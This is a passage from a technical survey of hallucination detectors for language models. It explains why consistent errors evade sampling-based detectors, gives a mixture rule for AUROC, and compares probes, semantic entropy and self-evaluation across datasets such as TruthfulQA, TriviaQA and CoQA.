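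*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests for this distinction by taking the answer a model gives with randomness switched off, then drawing 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer is a consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same thing as it does, and an inconsistent one if any sample differs. The classification therefore depends on the number of samples. A wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time would count as consistent in 46% of trials with 15 samples, but in 77% with five.

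### Why agreement hides an error

If a model's training text repeatedly gives one answer to a question, the model learns to put most of its probability on that answer. If the text contains little on the subject, the probability spreads over several answers of the right type, such as plausible names or dates. Disagreement among sampled answers reflects this spread, but it doesn't show whether the most probable answer is true, because a common myth can concentrate the probability as much as a common fact.

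Suppose a model answers each of three questions ten times:

| Question | Ten samples | Cluster shares | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the target of sotorasib? | G12D five times, G12C three times, G12V twice | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 |
| Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack? | "Yes" ten times | 1 | 0 |
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" ten times | 1 | 0 |

For the sotorasib question, the entropy is

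$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 1.03.$$

The semantic entropy is $-1\ln 1 = 0$ for both the myth about coughing and the fact about Paris, so it cannot separate them. If the model's main answer about sotorasib is G12D, this confabulation has a higher semantic entropy than the correct answer about Paris.

More samples would not solve the problem. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.99, 100 samples will include at least one different answer about 63% of the time, whether the likely answer is a myth or correct.

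Likelihood detectors have a similar weakness. If a myth's tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.11, and a well-known fact could easily score the same. A guessed name whose tokens average 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, so it is easier to detect.

Token probabilities retain some information about correctness even when the samples agree. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) examines answers whose samples all fall into one cluster, where semantic entropy is 0 by definition. In six of its seven datasets, the median token uncertainty was still higher for hallucinations than for correct answers. But the overlap was large. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these hallucinations had less token uncertainty than the median correct answer.

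Tan and colleagues measured how much worse each kind of detector performs on consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a dataset of science questions. For each model and dataset, they built one test set with only consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones, and added correct answers to both. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

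| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Every detector does worse on consistent errors, but AUROC drops by 0.33 to 0.47 for semantic entropy and by only 0.06 to 0.18 for the probes. Semantic entropy often falls below 0.5 because some correct answers vary between samples and so score higher than the consistent errors. If every consistent error and 80% of correct answers have an entropy of 0, the tied pairs count as half a point each and the rest count as zero, so the AUROC is 0.40.

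### The mixture rule

Most datasets provoke both kinds of error, and a detector's AUROC depends on the mix. Let $w$ be the share of hallucinations that are confabulations. The random hallucination in the definition of AUROC is a confabulation with probability $w$ and a consistent error with probability $1-w$, so

$$A = w\,A_{\text{conf}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cons}},$$

where $A_{\text{conf}}$ and $A_{\text{cons}}$ are the detector's AUROCs for each type of error against the same correct answers. Ties follow the same rule.

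The worked example of AUROC in the first section had three hallucinations, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the one with a score of 0.4 is a consistent error and the other two are confabulations. The confabulations get 5.5 points from their six pairs, an AUROC of 0.917, and the consistent error gets 2 points from its three pairs, an AUROC of 0.667. The average of these AUROCs, weighted by two-thirds and one-third, is 0.833, the same as the original 7.5 out of 9.

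Now suppose a sampling detector scores 0.85 on confabulations and 0.50 on consistent errors, while a probe scores 0.78 and 0.75. Their AUROCs on a mixed dataset are

$$A_{\text{sampling}} = 0.50 + 0.35w, \qquad A_{\text{probe}} = 0.75 + 0.03w.$$

| Share of errors that are confabulations | Sampling detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 78% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.76 |

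The probe outranks the sampling detector when confabulations make up less than about 78% of a dataset's errors. This threshold depends only on the size of each detector's lead. The probe leads by 0.25 on consistent errors and the sampling detector leads by 0.07 on confabulations, so they tie when the share of confabulations is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.07) = 0.78. The probe can therefore rank first even when three-quarters of the errors are confabulations.

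The rule is arithmetically exact for any single dataset in which each error belongs to one type. Using it to predict a ranking on another dataset also requires that correct answers have the same distribution of scores on both datasets, and that each detector separate each type of error from correct answers equally well on both. These conditions can fail if the questions get harder, so that the model is less consistent even when it answers correctly, or if the researcher retrains the probe. The share of answers that are hallucinations can differ between the datasets, because AUROC does not depend on it.

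The results of Tan and colleagues allow a test on real detectors, though they match the number of correct answers in their two test sets without saying whether the answers themselves are the same. For Mistral-12b on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scores 0.91 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on consistent ones, while the probe trained on SciQ scores 0.86 and 0.69. By the mixture rule, semantic entropy outperforms the probe only if more than about 82% of errors are inconsistent.

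That reversal does not occur in five of the eight combinations, where the same kind of probe beats semantic entropy on both types of error and the mix of errors affects only the size of its lead. Reversals are more common between semantic entropy and self-evaluation, neither of which is trained on labelled answers. In seven of the eight combinations, semantic entropy is better on inconsistent errors and self-evaluation is better on consistent ones, with crossing points between 57% and 85%.

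### How the mix differs between datasets

The mix can explain changes in ranking only if it varies a good deal between datasets. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, the share of hallucinations whose samples all fell into a single cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Even 39% would put the probe first in the example above. Some of the 99% may come from the clustering step, which has to group long summaries by meaning.

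In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) compared TruthfulQA with Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, using 16 older models. They turned both into multiple-choice tests and counted the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. They varied the prompt instead of sampling repeatedly from one prompt. An answer counted as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt gave the same choice at least 80% of the time.

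Most errors were stable on TruthfulQA but unstable on Med-HALT, although the models' accuracy on the two was broadly similar. For the largest model in each of six families, between 17% and 23% of TruthfulQA answers changed under at least one version of the prompt, compared with 31% to 61% on Med-HALT. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers shuffled the worked examples before the question on TruthfulQA but the answer options on Med-HALT, and shuffling options may affect a model's answers more.

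Ganesh and colleagues then asked whether four detection scores differed more between correct and wrong answers or between stable and changing ones. They averaged each score over the answers in each group, which gave 16 pairs of averages, one for each model, and ran a Wilcoxon test on the pairs. The test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least as large. These are the p-values for the two datasets:

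| Score | TruthfulQA, correct vs wrong | TruthfulQA, stable vs changing | Med-HALT, correct vs wrong | Med-HALT, stable vs changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.899 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Entropy | 0.063 | <0.001 | 0.404 | <0.001 |
| Surprisal (from embeddings) | 0.782 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| SelfCheck (based on SelfCheckGPT) | 0.065 | <0.001 | 0.003 | <0.001 |

On TruthfulQA, all four scores distinguish stable answers from changing ones, but none clearly distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that these techniques detect consistency and not correctness. That is too strong for Med-HALT and a third dataset, Wiki-FACTOR. On each, three of the four scores differ between correct and wrong answers, though the p-values don't measure how well a score would rank individual answers. Under the mixture rule, scores that measure consistency are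 useful where most errors are inconsistent. The results fit this rule better than they fit a general failure.

Subject matter can also change the mix of errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two models complete sentences about facts from the database Wikidata. For each error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject of the sentence and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated". One example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name in text.

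Associated errors need not be consistent errors, but they come from similarly concentrated probabilities. The answer's token probability separates them from correct answers no better than chance. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors. For the subjects with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%. Associated errors thus made up about 29% of errors on popular subjects and about 1% on obscure ones. A dataset about obscure people should therefore favour likelihood and sampling detectors more than one about celebrities, even if both use the same question templates.

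### Probes and self-evaluation on misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested probes on TruthfulQA with 11 models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fed each model a question with a correct or an incorrect answer and trained a logistic regression probe on the activations at the last token. No question appeared in both the training and test data. They computed semantic entropy from five samples per question, drawn at a temperature of 0.7.

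Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.58, against 0.77 to 0.92 for the probes. In the paper's main comparison, across four models, the ranges are 0.55–0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.80–0.94 for the probes. Average entropy was close to 0 for both correct answers (0.060) and incorrect ones (0.115). The incorrect answers showed slightly more uncertainty, but the difference was too small to be useful for detecting errors.

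The gap between probes and other detectors nearly disappears on other datasets. For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues compared self-evaluation with a simple probe that checks whether an answer's activations are closer to the average activations of correct answers or of incorrect ones.

| Detector, with Qwen2-7B | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER (factual claims) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
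| Nearest-average probe | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Self-evaluation scores slightly higher on CommonsenseQA but 0.45 lower on TruthfulQA. Another table in the paper reports 0.64 for self-evaluation on TruthfulQA with the same model, so the exact gap is uncertain but large either way. A model that assigns a high probability to a myth when it answers also tends to assign a high probability to "True" when it checks that answer.

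The comparison with semantic entropy is less fair than it looks. The probes had to separate correct from incorrect answers that the researchers supplied. Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score, so with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. It reached 0.58, so Cho and colleagues must have scored it on other answers, presumably the model's own.

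Supplied answers also seem easier for a probe to judge than the model's own. On CommonsenseQA, the nearest-average probe scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers the model chose. Cho and colleagues tried to repeat this check on 300 free-form TruthfulQA answers but dropped it because their two graders disagreed too often. In OpenHalDet, which scores models' own answers, the best probes reach only about 0.77 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

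### Do probes learn the style of the questions?

A probe might do well on TruthfulQA without detecting anything about truth, by learning which topics a model tends to get wrong or how the dataset's writers phrase a myth. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) warns in general terms that supervised probes can exploit regularities of a particular domain.

Topic cannot explain the results of Cho and colleagues, because every question comes with both correct and incorrect answers. Detecting that a question is about conspiracy theories does not help a probe choose between two answers to it. OpenHalDet includes only the model's own answer to each question, so a probe could score better there by using the fact that answers about conspiracy theories are often wrong.

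Style is harder to exclude. The true and false answers in TruthfulQA may differ in features such as negation and hedging, which *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove from truthfulness benchmarks. Cho and colleagues found that answer length alone gives an AUROC of only 0.54. Their probe, trained on the original answers, scored 0.93 on paraphrases. But the paraphrases only added a phrase such as "Simply put" before the original answer, so a probe that relied on the original wording would still have scored well.

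A steering experiment by Cho and colleagues is more suggestive. They added the probe's direction to the activations of Qwen2-7B, or subtracted it, while the model answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 0.52 when they added the direction and 0.61 when they subtracted it, while steering with a random direction changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A direction that encoded only style should not make answers more accurate. However, the grader counted the words that an answer shared with the correct and incorrect reference answers, so a change in style could also have changed the grades.

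Better evidence comes from datasets that do not focus on misconceptions. Tan and colleagues trained probes on SciQ and tested them on TriviaQA, and vice versa. The probes scored 0.69 to 0.79 on consistent errors, and the way TruthfulQA's writers phrase myths cannot explain these scores. The probes beat semantic entropy by at least 0.20 in every combination. Their lead over self-evaluation was smaller, and in one combination self-evaluation was better.

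*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about financial documents. When all eight sampled answers agreed, detectors based on the model's output fell towards chance. A probe that used only the activations from before the model began its answer scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the FinQA dataset. Because no answer existed yet, the probe must have picked up which questions the model tends to get wrong. This is closer to recognising a difficult topic than to detecting a false statement, but it can still be useful. A second dataset, TAT-QA, had only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers, too few to establish an advantage for the probe.

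A probe may also recognise a misconception without detecting that an answer is wrong. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares how early in the network probes can read each kind of information. Misconception probes reached 80% on the paper's measure 28% to 53% of the way through the layers, while correctness probes did not reach that level until 57% to 96% of the way through. The correctness probes were 74% to 79% accurate, compared with 75% for always guessing the more common label.

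Cheang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against probes. They trained and tested separate probes to distinguish correct answers from associated errors and from other errors. With LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on other errors. With Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.63 and 0.92. They argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling a learned association, which can be true or false.

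These results suggest that style and topic explain part of the probes' high scores on TruthfulQA, but not all of their advantage over sampling detectors. When style and topic cannot help much, probes score roughly 0.6 to 0.8 on confident errors. That is well below the 0.9 or more that some probes reach on supplied TruthfulQA answers, but usually higher than sampling detectors score.

### Confident errors that are not misconceptions

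Confident errors also occur on questions that aren't about myths. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for them on questions that a model can answer correctly. They took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another closed-book dataset, and kept those that a model got right six times out of six. They then put text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong.

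For each model, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. With Mistral-7B and the child's request, about 20% of the wrong answers began with a token that had a probability above 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, which was trained to follow requests, about 20% began with a token that had a probability above 0.9.

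Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. They compared the errors made under the child's request with those made under a story about two students taking a test. With Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions with a confident error under at least one prompt had one under both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

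The error probably doesn't come from a misconception in the training text, because the model answered the plain question correctly. The added text shifted the probability to a wrong answer. Sampling again with the same prompt would mostly reproduce that answer, but asking the question differently might expose the error.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use rephrasing to sort errors. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another closed-book dataset, wording each question up to 30 ways and using several instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if any variation produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt.

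Their "confabulation" means an error that persists, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here. The model may give a different wrong answer each time, so the error is not quite consistent either. "Persistent error" is a less confusing name.

Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed persistent errors and semantic illusions about equally often, at 34.2% and 35.6%. This makes sense if many of the persistent errors were guesses that varied between samples, which a sampling detector can flag. Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". Most persistent errors became expressions of uncertainty, and persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of all errors. The detectors missed 50.4% of the remaining persistent errors, compared with 35.9% of semantic illusions.

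The errors that persist after such an invitation are probably closer to consistent errors, and their higher miss rate fits that reading. That rate is an average over very different detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. Miss rates also depend on each detector's threshold and ignore false alarms, so they cannot be converted into AUROCs. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those using internal states caught the most persistent errors and those using the wording of the answer caught the fewest.

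### Whether newer models still make these errors

Larger models make fewer errors overall, but most of the improvement seems to come from a drop in confabulations. Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent errors (confabulations) and consistent errors (misconceptions) in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Simhi and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave wrong answers with as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes more.

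Such a change in the mix can change how detectors rank on the same dataset. Suppose a small model makes 80 confabulations and 20 consistent errors on a set of questions, so 80% of its errors are confabulations. By the mixture rule, the sampling detector from the earlier example beats the probe by 0.780 to 0.774. If a larger model makes 40 confabulations and the same 20 consistent errors, confabulations fall to 67% of errors and the probe leads by 0.77 to 0.73. This may be one reason rankings on TriviaQA differ between language models.

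Many consistent errors are also specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this to improve their probes. They had a second language model process the question and the answer, trained another probe on its activations and combined the two probes' scores. For probes trained on the other dataset, the AUROC on consistent errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The gain could be smaller on popular misconceptions, which different models may well have learned from the same web pages.

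Tan, Cho, Ganesh, Simhi and Kim and their colleagues tested only models with openly available weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so their results do not show how often the strongest models of 2026 make consistent errors. TruthfulQA would be a poor test of this because its questions and answers have been public since 2021, and newer models may have learned them in training.

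## Trivia answered from memory and questions about a passage

A model can answer from memory or from a text supplied with the question, and it tends to make different kinds of errors in each case. Detector studies mostly use TriviaQA to test memory and CoQA to test reading.

On a closed-book trivia question, the model's sampled answers agree if it recalls the answer and differ if it is guessing. Agreement therefore usually indicates a correct answer, except where the model has learned a misconception, and this suits both likelihood and sampling detectors.

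When the answer is in a passage, the model rarely needs to guess a name, but it may misread the text, for example by mistaking the date of a letter for the date of the event it describes. In a conversation, it may also take "he" or "there" to refer to the wrong person or place. Its answer is then often a phrase from the passage that would be correct for a different question.

A model can also answer from memory instead of from the passage. For example, if an old encyclopedia article lists nine planets and the question is how many it lists, a model that answers "eight" is right about the solar system, but the passage does not support its answer. If the memory is strong, every sample may repeat that answer. Such errors are probably rare on CoQA's children's stories, because a model has no memories of a character invented for the story. They are more likely with news reports and reference works.

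### A conversation worked by hand

A short passage in the style of CoQA might read, "Anna drove to her sister Ruth's farm on Friday. Their cousin Clara came by train on Saturday. Anna left on Sunday, but Clara stayed until Tuesday." The questioner asks in turn, "Who came by train?", "When did she leave?" and "How long was her visit?" The correct answers are Clara, Tuesday and three days.

The second question is difficult because "she" means Clara, but the only sentence with the word "left" is about Anna, so a model may answer "Sunday". One model might split its probability between the two readings, while another might put nearly all of it on the wrong one. The table gives invented but plausible scores for both versions of this error and for two correct answers.

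| Answer | Perplexity | Semantic entropy (five samples) | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunday", wrong, with hesitation | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| "Sunday", wrong, without hesitation | 1.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| "Clara", correct | 1.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| "Three days", correct | 1.67 | 1.05 | 0.10 |

The less confident model gives "Sunday" a probability of 0.6, so its perplexity is 1/0.6. Three of its samples are "Sunday" and two are "Tuesday". The other model gives "Sunday" a probability of 0.95 and repeats it in every sample, so perplexity and semantic entropy cannot distinguish this error from the correct answer "Clara".

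"Three days" gets high scores for a different reason. The model could equally well have answered "until Tuesday" or "from Saturday to Tuesday", and its samples include all three. Without the passage, "three days" does not imply "until Tuesday", so semantic entropy puts each phrasing in its own cluster, with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Perplexity also rises because the model divides its probability among the phrasings.

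Matching each wrong answer with each correct one gives an AUROC of 0.50 for perplexity, 0.38 for semantic entropy and 0.88 for self-evaluation. Four invented answers cannot show which detector is better, but they illustrate a difference in what the detectors compute. Self-evaluation estimates only whether the proposed answer is true, so it does not penalize an answer that could be phrased in other good ways. It can still repeat a misreading, as its low score for the second "Sunday" illustrates.

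Self-evaluation may also benefit from the passage. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues give the model the whole original prompt again, including any passage, along with the proposed answer. The model can therefore check a CoQA answer against the text, but on TriviaQA it can only use the same memory that produced the answer. The published AUROCs fit this explanation. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the 17 detectors.

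| Model | Self-evaluation, TriviaQA | Self-evaluation, CoQA | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 (6) | 0.77 (6) | 0.71 (14) | 0.59 (15) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 (12) | 0.71 (4) | 0.79 (11) | 0.62 (14) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 (5) | 0.75 (1) | 0.72 (11) | 0.58 (12) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 (5) | 0.75 (2) | 0.71 (12) | 0.55 (16) |

Self-evaluation ranks the same or higher on CoQA than on TriviaQA for all four models, while semantic entropy ranks lower for all four. On SQuAD v2, another dataset with passages, self-evaluation ranks first for all four models among detectors that need no labelled answers.

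A passage seems to help self-evaluation only under some prompts and question formats. Self-evaluation does badly on Belebele, which also supplies passages, and with the two Llama models it trails perplexity on the passage questions of HaluEval-QA. Yang and colleagues, who used different code and labels, got only 0.57 for self-evaluation on CoQA with Qwen3-8B.

### When correct answers disagree

Sampling detectors rely on the assumption that a model will give the same answer repeatedly if it has learned that answer. This assumption fails when a question has several correct answers. For example, NQ-Open, a closed-book dataset of real Google searches, includes a question about the revolution period of Venus in Earth years, and its reference answer gives both 224.7 days and 0.615 years. A sampling detector has to convert the units to recognize that these agree.

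Ambiguous questions are harder because their correct answers may differ in meaning. NQ-Open also includes a question about when the Tower of London was "finished being built", with 1078 as the answer. But kings went on extending the castle for two centuries, so a well-informed model could give any of several defensible dates. Sewon Min and three co-authors, who built AmbigQA from NQ-Open in 2020, found that more than half of NQ-Open's questions were ambiguous.

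A simple model shows what this costs. Suppose a detector can tell only whether the samples agree. Let $h$ be the share of hallucinations with disagreeing samples and $v$ the share of correct answers with disagreeing samples. Counting ties as half a point gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - v}{2}.$$

If sampled answers disagree for 70% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers, the AUROC is 0.80. If ambiguity and free phrasing raise the rate for correct answers to 40%, the AUROC falls to 0.65, even though the detector still catches 70% of hallucinations. Drawing more samples would not help, since it would only reveal more of the valid answers.

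### Two closed-book datasets with different results

If the closed-book format determined which detectors work, TriviaQA and NQ-Open should give similar results. Yang and colleagues tested 12 existing detectors and their own criteria-based one on both datasets. They labelled answers by BLEURT similarity and averaged the AUROCs over five random data splits.

| Detector | TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B |
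|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-entropy | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| SAPLMA | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Criteria-based detector | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, LN-entropy scores 0.74 on TriviaQA but 0.52 on NQ-Open, which is barely better than guessing. The standard deviation across splits is about 0.02, so the choice of split does not explain the gap. Ambiguous questions in NQ-Open cannot be the whole cause either, because Qwen3-8B was given the same questions and the detector does slightly better on NQ-Open with that model. What each model has learned and how it phrases its answers must also matter.

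A detector's score also depends on which grader labels the answers. When Yang and colleagues replaced BLEURT with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, LN-entropy's AUROC on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.74 to 0.53, about the same effect as changing the dataset.

Detectors don't reliably rank similarly across closed-book datasets either. For the 12 existing detectors, the rank correlation between TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which are both closed-book, is 0.28 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 with Qwen3-8B. Between TriviaQA and CoQA, which has passages, it is 0.48 with Llama and 0.76 with Qwen. The TriviaQA ranking is therefore closer to the CoQA ranking with Llama and to the NQ-Open ranking with Qwen, although correlations over 12 detectors are imprecise.

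The criteria-based detector varies less than most across the datasets, but part of its lead probably comes from its training. Yang and colleagues trained it to predict the BLEURT similarity between an answer and its reference, and the test labels come from the same measure. When they used DeepSeek-V3 instead for both the training targets and the test labels on TriviaQA, its lead over SAPLMA nearly vanished (0.804 versus 0.800).

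### Whether the training data covered the question

If closed-book errors come from missing knowledge, a record of the model's training text might help predict them. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using the RedPajama-INCITE models, whose training text is public. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of it and counted how often short sequences from each question and answer occurred. For a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, for example, "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times and "21, 1848", part of the publication date, about 4,600 times.

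On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, questions made of common sequences were somewhat more likely to get correct answers, with an AUROC of about 0.6. On CoQA, the frequency of a question's sequences had no measurable relation to correctness. One would expect this difference if CoQA's passages make up for gaps in the model's memory.

On CoQA, common answers were more often correct. Zhang and colleagues found that this relation was strong when they required an exact match with a reference answer, but weaker when they accepted partial overlap in words. Common phrases may be easier to match exactly, in which case the relation reflects the grading method more than how well the model reads the passage.

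They also trained small classifiers on the average log-probability of the answer, with and without the counts. The test sets held equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the accuracies of the shallowest decision tree, using raw counts and exact-match labels:

| Dataset | Log-probability only | With counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.773 | 0.781 |
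| CoQA | 0.712 | 0.728 |
| NQ-Open | 0.588 | 0.727 |

The gain on NQ-Open looks large but rests on little data. Nearly all the published NQ-Open accuracies are multiples of 1/165, as five runs with 33 test answers each would produce. If the test sets were that small, adding the counts led to between four and five more correctly classified answers per run. A single threshold on the log-probability did better than the tree, with an accuracy of 0.642, and compared with that threshold the gain is only about three answers per run.

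Some of the errors that the counts caught were failures to answer rather than false memories. One branch of a decision tree isolated 57 wrong answers, and in all three examples that Zhang and colleagues give from it, the model had written only "Q:", copying the format of the prompt. A rule that rejects empty answers would catch these without an index of the training data.

### Combining detectors

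If different datasets favour different detectors, using several at once might be safer than choosing one. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) combined four sampling detectors: lexical similarity, semantic entropy, alpha semantic entropy and the spectral eigenvalue score. Alpha semantic entropy clusters the answers by a different method from semantic entropy. The spectral eigenvalue score treats the samples as a network linked by similarity and estimates how many groups it contains.

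The method needs a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly, usually 1,000 of them. For each detector $j$, it compares the new question's score $t_j$ with the scores in this set:

$$q_j = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \geq t_j}{1 + \text{size of the calibration set}}.$$

A small $q_j$ means that few correctly answered questions score that high. The method sorts the four $q_j$ values from smallest to largest and flags the question if the smallest is below $c/4$, the next below $c/2$, the next below $3c/4$ or the largest below $c$. In the version with a theoretical guarantee, limiting false alarms to 10% requires $c$ to be at most 0.048. To be flagged, a question then needs, for example, one score that only about 1% of correctly answered questions reach, or four scores that fewer than 5% reach. In the experiments, the researchers tuned $c$ to get the false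 alarm rate they wanted.

The table gives each AUROC on CoQA, followed by the one on TriviaQA.

| Detector | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-v2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.84 / 0.95 |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.96 |
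| Spectral eigenvalue | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.96 |
| Combined | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.97 |

The combination ranks first on both datasets with three of the models, by margins of 0.005 to 0.015. With Mistral-7B, the spectral score beats the combination on both. The stronger reason to combine detectors is that it protects against choosing a bad one. Lexical similarity is the best single detector on CoQA with two of the models, but the worst on TriviaQA with every model. At a 10% false alarm rate on TriviaQA, it catches 30% to 57% of the hallucinations, while the combination catches 82% to 91%.

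Lexical similarity may do better on CoQA because correct samples there tend to copy words from the passage and so share wording. Correct samples recalled from memory can differ in wording, since a name can appear with or without a first name or title.

The absolute scores probably overstate how well all these detectors work. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli label questions instead of single answers, and a question counts as correct only if at least 18 of its 20 samples sufficiently resemble the reference. A question that the model gets right 15 times out of 20 counts as a hallucination. This rule puts most questions with mixed samples in the hallucination group, which a sampling detector is meant to flag.

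For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scores 0.92 on TriviaQA and 0.83 on CoQA under this rule, but 0.71 and 0.59 in OpenHalDet. OpenHalDet labels one answer per question and draws only five samples, and both differences may contribute to its lower scores.

### Why CoQA still ranks detectors much as TriviaQA does

OpenHalDet's rankings on TriviaQA and CoQA correlate at 0.66 to 0.92, which is surprising given how differently the errors arise. The main reason seems to be that CoQA is harder for nearly every detector, which lowers the scores without changing the order much. From TriviaQA to CoQA, the average AUROC falls by 0.09 with Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.13 with Qwen3-8B, and with each model 16 of the 17 detectors score lower.

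Many of the detectors also measure nearly the same quantity. Perplexity, lexical similarity, semantic entropy and EigenScore all respond to how widely the model spreads its probability. The model spreads it in much the same way whether it is uncertain about whom "she" refers to or about the name of a prime minister. Valid variation in phrasing then lowers the performance of all these detectors together. Li and colleagues retrain the probes on each dataset, so the probes can learn whatever distinguishes errors in that dataset.

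For Qwen3-8B, the inference version of SelfCheckGPT falls from 4th place on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.84, to 14th on CoQA, with an AUROC of 0.55. Excluding it and the duplicated LN-entropy scores, the eight remaining detectors that need no training or fitting rank in the same order on both datasets, except that two neighbours, semantic entropy and the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT, swap places.

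One possible reason for the inference version's poor result is that the OpenHalDet implementation leaves the question out of the inference model's input when checking answers for contradictions. Without the question, two different names given as trivia answers still look incompatible, but "in the kitchen" and "with her sister" look compatible even if only one of them answers the question. Short answers may make this worse, but TriviaQA's answers are also short.

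### What CoQA leaves out of real conversation

CoQA has about 16 questions per conversation, all about the same text. Real users change the subject, add documents, correct the assistant and return to something it said earlier. An assistant can also ask which person the user means, but a model tested on CoQA has to answer.

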